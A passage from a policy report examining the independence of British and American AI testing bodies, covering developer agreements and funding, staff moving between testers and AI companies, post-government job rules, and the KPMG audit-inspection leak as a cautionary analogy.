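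Some experts doubt that the filter protects anyone. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a nuclear safety background and is the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, called Anthropic's promise security theatre in Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025). She argued that a model contains only information from its training data, so if Claude's included no nuclear secrets, it has none to give away. One reply is that a model could still help by piecing together public information much faster than a person could. NNSA's year of testing should have shown whether Claude can do this to a dangerous degree, but the findings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Khlaaf is right.

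### Whether other developers took up the filter

Anthropic offered its approach to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with other large AI companies. The company hoped that any developer could build a similar filter with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that this would be easy.

Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) listed classifiers as one possible safeguard but named no developer that had adopted Anthropic's. The Forum had held workshops with nuclear security experts throughout 2025. It chose to study the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of power plants, partly because the experts could discuss these without the highly classified information that weapons design involves. Even so, companies that lacked realistic details of the threats because of secrecy found it hard to design tests or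 decide how much risk to accept.

The Forum also questioned how much filtering knowledge can achieve. An attacker's main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, so governments might gain more by better protecting nuclear sites than by restricting models' outputs. This argument applies best to theft and sabotage, the Forum's subjects. A group that already had the material would still need to know how to build a weapon.

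Other developers may have built such filters without announcing them. But a classifier is probably easier to copy than the collaboration with NNSA. A competitor would also need the agency to spend months testing its models, agree on what it could share and check the results, and NNSA has a limited number of people who can do this.

### What AISI's agreements promise

The British government has published the memoranda of understanding that its technology department, which includes AISI, signed with three developers: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

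| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for AISI |
| Joint research | Continued work with AISI on abilities, security risks and ways to reduce them | Possible safety research and joint work on safeguards | Joint research on safety, security and society's resilience |
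| Sharing information | Data on how people use Anthropic's models | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | More exchange with AISI, including signs that AI progress is speeding up |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but a separate research agreement provides for joint publications |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding, lasts 36 months |

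Google DeepMind made the most specific commitments. Its separate research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers shared data, shared ideas and joint publications. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe plans to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how AI may affect the economy, and how a model can harm a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only the first two of these among its initial subjects.

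None of the three memoranda specifies whether AISI may publish an unfavourable finding about a model when the developer objects. Joint publications don't resolve this, because both sides must agree to them. The answer may be in unpublished agreements. All three memoranda allow separate binding agreements, and Anthropic has mentioned the agreements under which each government body tested its safeguards. A developer's right to delay or veto a report would matter more to AISI's independence than anything in the published texts.

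The memoranda also cover business unrelated to testing. The department agreed to explore a version of Google's Gemini for government departments, OpenAI's possible role in British data centres, and the use of Anthropic's models in public services. It therefore wants products and investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a conflict-of-interest clause, but it covers only procurement and is meant to ensure that taking part gives Google no advantage when it bids for government contracts. No similar clause protects AISI's findings from the department's commercial interests.

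The memoranda gave Britain little protection against the White House's request of September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the companies were American and the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic broke no written promise by keeping Mythos 5.1 from AISI, because its memorandum did not commit it to sharing any model. Access returned in October after Britain's AI minister lobbied for it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

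### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

Developers also help to fund AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI had given £5.6 million of this. Microsoft had also contributed, but the announcements do not specify how much.

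Some of the support is computing power. The UK government valued Amazon's offer at up to £5 million in credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic was also providing computing resources. Google DeepMind is not listed as a backer, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists one of the company's research scientists as an advisory board member, along with Zico Kolter. The list gives Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but omits his seat on OpenAI's board, which Transformer had reported at the launch.

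OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects receive grants. This is plausible for the first round. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. OpenAI's grant let the fund support more of these projects. In February the government promised a later round for that summer, which might have given donors more time to make their preferences known. Applications have since closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

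The grants go to outside researchers and do not pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. Still, AISI has accepted a large contribution to its work from a company it tests, and may want another. There is no public sign that the contribution has led AISI to soften a finding. AISI published its Zero Energy results about nine months after the grant.

### Advising a developer and judging its product

AISI has said that its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. The second purpose can compromise the first, because a poor verdict on a safeguard that AISI helped to repair will reflect badly on AISI's advice. The same conflict arose in the testing of British building products.

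AISI had spent months helping to improve OpenAI's safeguards before OpenAI told the public that AISI viewed them favourably. AISI may well be right, since few people outside OpenAI had studied the safeguards so closely. But readers have to trust AISI and OpenAI, which both wanted the work to succeed.

The conflict is milder when a tester only finds faults. OpenAI decided how to fix most of the faults AISI reported, so AISI was not assessing its own designs, and a tester that finds a fault has good reason to check that it is fixed. The testers seem to have gone further with Anthropic. They also gave the company their views on what evidence it needed, how to monitor a model after release and how to respond quickly to new attacks. If either body later decides whether Anthropic's evidence is good enough, it will be applying a standard it helped to develop.

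The Zero Energy report shows that AISI will publish alarming results about a company it has advised. The evidence is weak, though, because the test did not cover safeguards and AISI had no fix of its own to defend. It would be stronger evidence if AISI reported the failure of a safeguard it had helped improve. The companies' September 2025 accounts describe failures, but the companies chose which ones to include and presented them as problems they had fixed or were working on.

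Defenders of the arrangement can reply that findings do little good unless someone acts on them. Neither government body can order a developer to change its product. If the American centre had told only other officials about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, users would have remained exposed, and if it had published them at once, attackers could have used them before OpenAI acted. Telling the company was the quickest way to protect people. Anthropic also found that testers who worked with it over a long period discovered more complex flaws than a single evaluation would have. A testing body that worked less closely with developers would be more independent but would know less about the systems it tested.

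This argument is convincing for telling developers about flaws, but less convincing as a defence of everything else the testing bodies did. They could report a flaw without advising on the repair, publish their own account once users were safe, and have someone else do the final test. At OpenAI, AISI had concentrated on biological misuse and the American centre on the security of ChatGPT Agent, so each could have checked the repairs that followed from the other's work. At Anthropic, both had worked on the same classifiers, so someone else would have had to check the repairs.

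## Staff moves between testing bodies and AI developers in Britain and the United States

AISI can advise developers on their safeguards partly because some of its staff used to work for developers. A tester who later joins a company brings knowledge of safeguards, of AISI's methods and perhaps of competitors' models. Only some of the people who have moved appear in public records, and most of those were senior.

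### From developers into government

The British government presents recruitment from developers as a strength. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), a junior minister's written answer to Parliament, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as sources of AISI's technical talent. Jade Leung, OpenAI's governance lead, left in 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving joined AISI from Google DeepMind as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

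Someone who turned down $2 million a year from a developer for AISI's usual maximum salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) would earn about 90% less. Some who made this choice described it to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". Such tours are temporary, so AISI should expect many of its testers to leave after a few years. Those who came from developers may well go back.

Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first few days there, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that leading AI companies made in May 2024. Few civil servants could have done this. But Google was one of those companies, and Irving had only recently left its AI laboratory. There is no sign that he favoured Google, and the government would probably have struggled to find someone with the same knowledge who had not recently worked for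 one of the companies.

Staff who come from developers may also bring the companies' assumptions. When Irving joined AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, which had better access to the most advanced models. He now calls this a "bad take" and partly blames the narrow outlook he had acquired at an AI lab. He thinks company safety teams keep to a fairly narrow range of strategies because of what they are best placed to do, their shared preferences and some groupthink. If he is right, a testing body that hired only from developers might look mainly for the dangers that developers already recognise. AISI has some protection against this because it also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

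A tester who owns shares in a developer has a more concrete conflict, because they can profit from a favourable finding. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early. When he took charge of the original taskforce in June 2023, he agreed terms with the most senior official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed it. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI as his investments directly within the taskforce's scope. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his investment in Faculty, another technology company, although officials considered it out of scope.

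The buyers paid the price from the date Hogarth became chair, even though the sales came later. This meant he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment, including anything he did himself. He missed a large rise in value as a result. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. A stake worth £10,000 at the lower valuation could have grown to as much as £2.25 million, though probably less, because issuing new shares dilutes existing ones. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the newspaper.

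Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within AISI's scope, to take no part in government purchases from companies in which he had an interest, and to share no confidential information with outside interests. Because these promises depend on him keeping them, they are a weaker safeguard than selling his Anthropic shares, which removed his reason to favour the company.

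A code of conduct for board members of public bodies required Hogarth to declare all this. The code does not cover the engineers who run the tests, some of whom presumably arrived with shares in a former employer. As civil servants, they have to follow other rules on conflicts of interest, but AISI does not appear to publish their holdings.

### Where people have gone

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, left in February 2025 after a year in the job. During that year, Insurance Journal noted when she left, the centre agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She now heads the beneficial deployments team at Anthropic, which tries to spread the benefits of AI and does not test models. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes a career in law, economic policy and financial technology, including a post in the Biden White House. Anthropic probably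 hired her more for her knowledge of government than for any skill in testing.

Her move still raises two of the usual concerns about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the firms it oversees or tests. She had overseen an agreement with Anthropic, which later employed her, and she had run the centre while it tested o1, a model made by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Nothing public suggests that she favoured Anthropic while in office or passed on information about OpenAI afterwards.

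The best-known people to leave AISI have not gone to developers. Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment research nonprofit while continuing to advise AISI. Allaire went to Meridian Labs, where he still works with AISI on Inspect. In September 2026 Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said she would remain as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

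AISI therefore kept some access to all three, so their departures did less damage than losing a tester to a developer would. That tester would have to stop helping AISI and might start preparing a model for its tests. But senior people announce their moves, and their choices are weak evidence of what young engineers do after a couple of years on the red team.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the technical staff who have moved from AISI or the American centre to developers. The closest British record is DSIT's list of its decisions about the new jobs of people leaving the department. DSIT recorded no decisions between April and September 2024. However, departments only have to publish decisions about senior civil servants, so most of AISI's engineers could join OpenAI or Anthropic without appearing on the list.

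The share of departing AISI staff who join developers is missing, and it could be large enough to matter. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, so about 50 leave each year. If one in five of them joined a developer, the companies would gain ten people a year who knew AISI's methods, but if one in 50 did, they would gain only one. AISI may also be hiring more people from developers than it loses to them, which would mostly benefit the public, but outsiders cannot tell without figures for both directions.

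A count of moves would also omit testers who are lenient with a developer because they hope to work there, but who never take a job with it. Economists have looked for this effect mainly in finance and auditing, where there are many more moves to study.

### The American centre in 2026

The American centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The White House pushed him out after four days, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior people in the White House had not known in advance that he had been chosen.

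Anthropic and the administration were then in a bitter dispute. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account, telling the Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction and thanking Burns for his willingness to serve. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then dropped him almost at once. The department gave no reason for the change. The Post's explanation is more convincing because The Wall Street Journal later reported, also citing unnamed officials, that the White House had asked Burns to resign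 and that some in government blamed the feud with Anthropic.

Caution about Burns was reasonable. He would have been responsible for judging his former employer's models, and the director of a small centre cannot easily stand aside whenever Anthropic comes up. But Hogarth's case shows that governments have other ways to deal with such a conflict. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Giving up the stock was the most important step in dealing with the conflict. Ball has since joined an AI developer himself, and by July was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

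The White House seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular, as it was not applying a general rule against people from industry. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Objecting to particular companies may hurt recruitment more than a general rule would, because candidates could check a rule before applying but cannot predict which company the White House will be in dispute with next.

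A formal bar on industry experience would exclude a large share of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, because they learned to do it at the few companies that build them. The centre already finds it hard to hire. Michael Kratsios, the President's top science and technology official, told a House committee in July that expert testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", the same phrase AISI's staff had used, and said that this would take more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would double the centre's budget to $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the real need was closer to $100 million. More money would help with salaries, but it would do less to reassure someone who had watched Burns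 give up his shares and lose the job within a week.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no such ties. He had spent his career in government science and academia, and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, although the department did not mention this in its April statement announcing him as the centre's next director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration did not disclose why he left. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November, according to the Associated Press.

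While its leaders were changing, the centre lost control over what it could publish. In May White House officials told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes this as part of a struggle over who should evaluate models. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more, while some other officials thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group.

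The instruction covered every assessment, not only details that might help attackers. It began as a pause while the order was being introduced, but was still in force five months later. The centre kept testing models internally, so officials could still use the results, but the public could no longer learn whether a model had done badly.

No developer is known to have asked for the halt. OpenAI, which the centre tests, was among its defenders. It argued for a stronger centre with more resources and responsibilities, and its executives had pressed administration officials to preserve the centre's role. OpenAI may have valued competent testing, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian body it had worked with since the Biden administration, because the security agencies might delay its releases. A company's support for its tester is therefore weak evidence that the tester is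 either good or captured. In this case, though, the pressure on the centre's independence came from politicians.

The White House's influence over the centre had been growing since the spring. CNA relays a report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it in about April. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to the same two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. By November, staff were also being asked to report to the White House informally.

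Being close to a head of government does not necessarily stop a testing body from publishing. Leung was the British Prime Minister's adviser on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that AISI would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI still published its alarming Zero Energy results that December. So far, the important difference between the British and American bodies has been whether politicians let them publish. The British arrangement could still go wrong if a future prime minister gave AISI the instruction that Cairncross gave the American centre.

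The American centre also had less visible effect on the models. Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by the American centre. AISI has more than three times the staff, which may explain much of the difference. The companies may also have left out weaknesses that the centre reported.

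### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The public record of Matt Clifford's move from British public life to Anthropic is unusually full because a parliamentary committee asked ministers to explain it. Clifford, an entrepreneur, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) from its foundation. ARIA spends public money on high-risk scientific research and does not test AI models, but in 2023 Clifford had helped to set up the taskforce that became AISI and to prepare the summit at which Sunak announced the institute. He later advised the Prime Minister on AI.

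On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, a London-based job dealing with governments outside North America. Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026) reports that Sunak had also taken a position at the company. Clifford at first intended to continue chairing ARIA.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July. They assessed whether Clifford could hold both posts and agreed terms with him in August, according to a letter from the science minister to the committee (McDonald, 2026). He would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's confidential information was not to be used to the company's advantage. The department's most senior official approved the arrangement.

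The arrangement lasted only days after it became public. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's new post a "global lobbying role" and his plan to keep the old one a "clear conflict of interest". Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone leave the room.

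Clifford decided to resign two days later. He announced it on 7 September, saying that he did not want his new job to become a distraction from ARIA's work, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports. The minister agreed that he could stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, on stricter terms:

- Clifford would take no part in decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through their effect on the wider AI sector.
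- He would not use what he learned as chair to help Anthropic, and ARIA would avoid sharing sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
- ARIA and Anthropic would agree no partnerships during the period.
- He would not use the chair to promote Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He would raise any public position taken by Anthropic that might conflict with his duties at ARIA.

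ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using these measures. The ban on partnerships is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a new partnership would probably become public. The other measures depend heavily on Clifford's judgement. Even if he left a meeting about AI funding, he would still know what he had learned in four years of earlier meetings. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

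The officials' first answer to the conflict had some basis, since public bodies often manage conflicts by keeping a member out of certain decisions. But this approach suits a board member with one awkward shareholding better than a chair whose new employer has an interest in much of the organisation's work. The department seems to have accepted some of the criticism, because the minister asked officials to look at ways to strengthen how it handles such conflicts.

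What Clifford will do at Anthropic matters more to AISI. He helped found the institute three years earlier but did not run its tests, so he probably has little to teach Anthropic about passing them. He does know how British ministers and officials make decisions about AI. AISI needs Anthropic's consent to test its models, and that consent was in doubt in the month he changed jobs. He might argue inside the company for giving AISI access, or he might help Anthropic get more from the government in return, though there is no public evidence of either yet.

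### The rules on jobs after government

The terms Clifford agreed to dealt mainly with holding two posts at once. Britain's separate *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* would cover an AISI tester who left the civil service to join a developer. The rules apply to all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts, but their effect depends on seniority.

| Grade | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need approval | Who decides | Publication |
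|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | All | The Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | Usually |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Those that meet one of seven conditions | The department | In summary |
| Everyone below | One year, or exceptionally two | Those that meet one of seven conditions | The department | Not required |

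Most AISI testers are probably in the bottom row. They would normally still need approval to join a developer, because the seven conditions include having dealt officially with the new employer in the previous two years and having seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Someone who had tested both Claude and GPT models and applied to Anthropic would meet both conditions.

The department can approve the job or attach conditions for up to two years after the person's last day. The conditions can impose a cooling-off period before the job starts, forbid lobbying, or bar the person from part of the new employer's business. The government's guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* allows a department to advise against a job if no condition would make it safe, for example because the person has seen commercially sensitive information. Only permanent secretaries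 face a standard minimum wait, which is three months and can be waived.

Officials may not have to wait before starting a new job. DSIT's records show that Blake Bower, the director of its Digital Economy Unit, left on 14 April 2024 and became IBM's director of government and regulatory affairs the next day. Liam Wilkinson, its head of AI incubation, left on 31 March 2026 and started at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, 13 days later. DSIT had told him to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve his future employer until he left government (DSIT, 2026). Neither man worked for AISI, but DSIT would also have decided on an AISI tester's application at the time.

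A waiting period before joining a developer might be more useful in AI testing than in most government work, because tests can go out of date as quickly as Zero Energy did. After six months, a tester's knowledge of particular tests would be much less valuable. The rules let the government pay people while they wait, which would cost about £72,500 for six months at the top of AISI's pay scale. The wait would also be hard on the researcher, because half a year is a long time to be away from the newest models.

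The guidance treats a return to a former profession as a reason for leniency, because the person already had experience in the field. This suits AISI badly. An engineer who came to AISI from Google DeepMind could find it easier to move there than a colleague who came from a university, although the company would learn just as much about its competitors from either of them.

The rules also let people use the skills and experience they gained in government, but forbid them to use or disclose privileged information. This is fair to employees, who could hardly work otherwise, but tacit knowledge is hard to classify. The answers to a held-back test are clearly privileged, while a sense of which weaknesses AISI tends to look for, and how long it keeps trying, could reasonably count as experience. A developer preparing for a test might find that more useful than the answers.

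Enforcement relies mostly on reputation. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs it was "dead in the water, next to useless". According to *ACOBA's closure* (2025), the government closed the committee and gave its work on civil servants to the independent Civil Service Commission, which already regulated recruitment. The Commission publishes breaches on its website and in its annual report. Neither the rules nor the guidance mentions a fine, although other laws make it a crime to leak official secrets.

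The change did little for ordinary testers, because departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves, as the head of the Commission acknowledged in *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025). The Commission is designing regular audits of how departments handle these applications, according to Civil Service World's *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*. If it publishes the results in enough detail, they could provide the missing count of moves from AISI to developers.

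American law has harsher penalties but leaves people freer to choose their next job. The main statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, restricts what former federal officials may say to the government on someone else's behalf. Officials who worked personally and substantially on a specific matter, such as an agreement with a named company, may never try to influence the government about that matter for a new employer. If they were merely responsible for the matter during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their former agency on any subject. A breach can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if it was wilful, as well as civil penalties. A related law, section 208, bars current officials from working on a matter that would affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with.

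This law did not prevent Kelly from joining Anthropic. It presumably bars her from lobbying the government for the company over the testing agreement she oversaw, but she may advise colleagues who do the lobbying. The law is even less likely to affect testers, because developers hire them to work on models, not to lobby. An engineer could leave the American centre and immediately start helping a developer prepare for the centre's next evaluation, as long as the engineer disclosed nothing confidential and let someone else talk to the government.

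## KPMG and the audit inspectors it hired

Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired two inspectors from the American body that reviews company audits because it wanted help with its next inspections. Through them, it learned which audits the body planned to examine, which was confidential. KPMG later admitted the facts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and prosecutors charged six people. The public record is therefore much fuller than for any departure from an AI testing body.

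### Why the board keeps its choices secret

An auditor checks a company's accounts and tells investors whether the accounts are reliable. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee auditors, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds brought down both companies' auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains.

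The board cannot check every audit, so it inspects a sample that it chooses partly by risk (PCAOB, 2021). Inspectors read the workpapers (the auditors' record of what they checked and found) and question the people who did the work. The most serious finding is that the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The share of inspected audits with this finding is the firm's deficiency rate.

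The board gives a firm little notice of which audits it will inspect, and it never reveals how it chose them. If a firm carries out 1,000 audits and 400 are deficient, a random inspection of 50 should find about 20 deficient, or 40%. A firm that had the list in advance could repair those 20, and the board would find no deficient audits even though 380 remained. A developer that trains its model on test questions spoils an AI evaluation in much the same way.

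### How KPMG got the lists

The main account of the scheme is the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the order that settled the case against the firm. The 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% a year earlier, and the SEC's accounting staff had strongly criticized the firm. As part of its effort to improve, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the board who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG.

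Shortly before he left the board in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files he thought might be useful in his new job. They included the list of KPMG audits the board would inspect that year, the subjects inspectors would concentrate on, and the criteria for choosing audits. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked about the inspections. David Middendorf, who was in charge of audit quality, wanted to know whether the board would inspect a particular bank. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Within about a week, Sweet had handed over the complete list.

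The list came too late for KPMG to change its records, because the firm had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits. Instead, Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the board had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the following year's choices. The criteria were probably more useful than the list in the long run, because each list covers only one year.

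Sweet then pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still led inspections at the board. Meanwhile, she sent him a confidential document and told him that the board had cancelled one of its KPMG inspections. She joined the firm that August.

The next list came from Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader, who still worked at the board and was angry that it had passed him over for promotion. On 28 March 2016 he called Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already given its opinions on these companies' accounts, but it was still within the 45 days that auditing standards allowed for assembling the final workpapers.

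Middendorf and three colleagues, including Sweet, decided to review the workpapers again. Seven of the banks on the list belonged to an internal programme that monitored how KPMG audited loan-loss allowances, which are banks' estimates of how much of their lending will not be repaid. To hide the purpose of the review, David Britt, one of the partners, told staff that it was routine and covered all 35 banks in the programme. Sweet, Holder and others suggested changes for the seven, and the audit teams chose which changes to make.

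In early 2017 Wada passed on a preliminary list and then what appeared to be the final one, with 47 clients. This list was more valuable than the last because the audits were still under way. Wada also sent Holder his résumé in the hope of a job at KPMG, according to The Accountant. When Sweet asked what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". But one of the partners whom Sweet warned suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the board.

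### The effect on inspection results

Inspectors had often faulted how KPMG audited general loan-loss allowances, but its 2016 inspections had produced no such criticism. The board had cited two of the bank audits Sweet had reviewed as good examples to learn from. Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, worried that if the firm could not get the next list, it would struggle to explain a return to its old results.

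After KPMG confessed, the board withheld the 2016 results and inspected ten other banks to replace those KPMG had known about. Six of the ten audits had deficiencies in their treatment of loan-loss allowances. If the seven audits KPMG had reworked were no better or worse than these ten, the chance that all six deficient audits would fall among the ten is about 1 in 59:

(10 choose 6) ÷ (17 choose 6) = 210 ÷ 12,376 ≈ 1.7%

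The comparison is rough because it assumes that the board had inspected all seven, and because the inspectors who examined the ten replacements knew that KPMG had been cheating and may have looked harder. Even so, the leak probably accounts for much of the apparent improvement. The revised report for 2016 listed deficiencies in 22 of 51 audits, or 43%. In 2017 half of KPMG's inspected audits failed, the second time since 2010 that its failure rate had reached that level, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. None of the other Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY and PwC) had reached 50% in that period.

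KPMG reworked the files after investors already had its opinions on the seven banks, so the changes altered the evidence inspectors would see but did not benefit investors.

### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019. The penalty also covered a separate scandal in which its auditors had shared answers to internal training exams. Some had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link, and passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. The PCAOB (2022) later fined Scott Marcello, the former head of KPMG's audit practice, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The fine was the PCAOB's largest settled penalty against an individual at the time.

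The criminal cases went less well for the government. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. In 2019, a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

Wire fraud requires the fraudster to be after money or property, so the appeal depended on whether a list of inspections is property. The trial judge at first thought it was, because the board had spent time and resources making the lists. Then the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of property in a 2020 case, and in 2022 an appeals court held that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded, in a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit,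 that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the appeals court sent the case back so that prosecutors could drop the charges.

The convictions of the defendants who had pleaded guilty were vacated next. In *United States v. Middendorf* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York vacated Britt's conviction and the order that had removed him from the country. Whittle's and Sweet's convictions were vacated in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners’ Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024). Holder's was the last to be vacated. She had already served eight months in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

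Nobody disputed that the lists had leaked, and most of the professional consequences remained. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) notes that all six faced bars on appearing before the SEC and that most lost or gave up their accounting licences. But American fraud law now gives less protection to public bodies that rely on secret tests than it seemed to in 2019. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty if someone leaked the American AI centre's held-back tests, although a court might treat the centre differently because it is not a regulator.

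### Two theories of the revolving door

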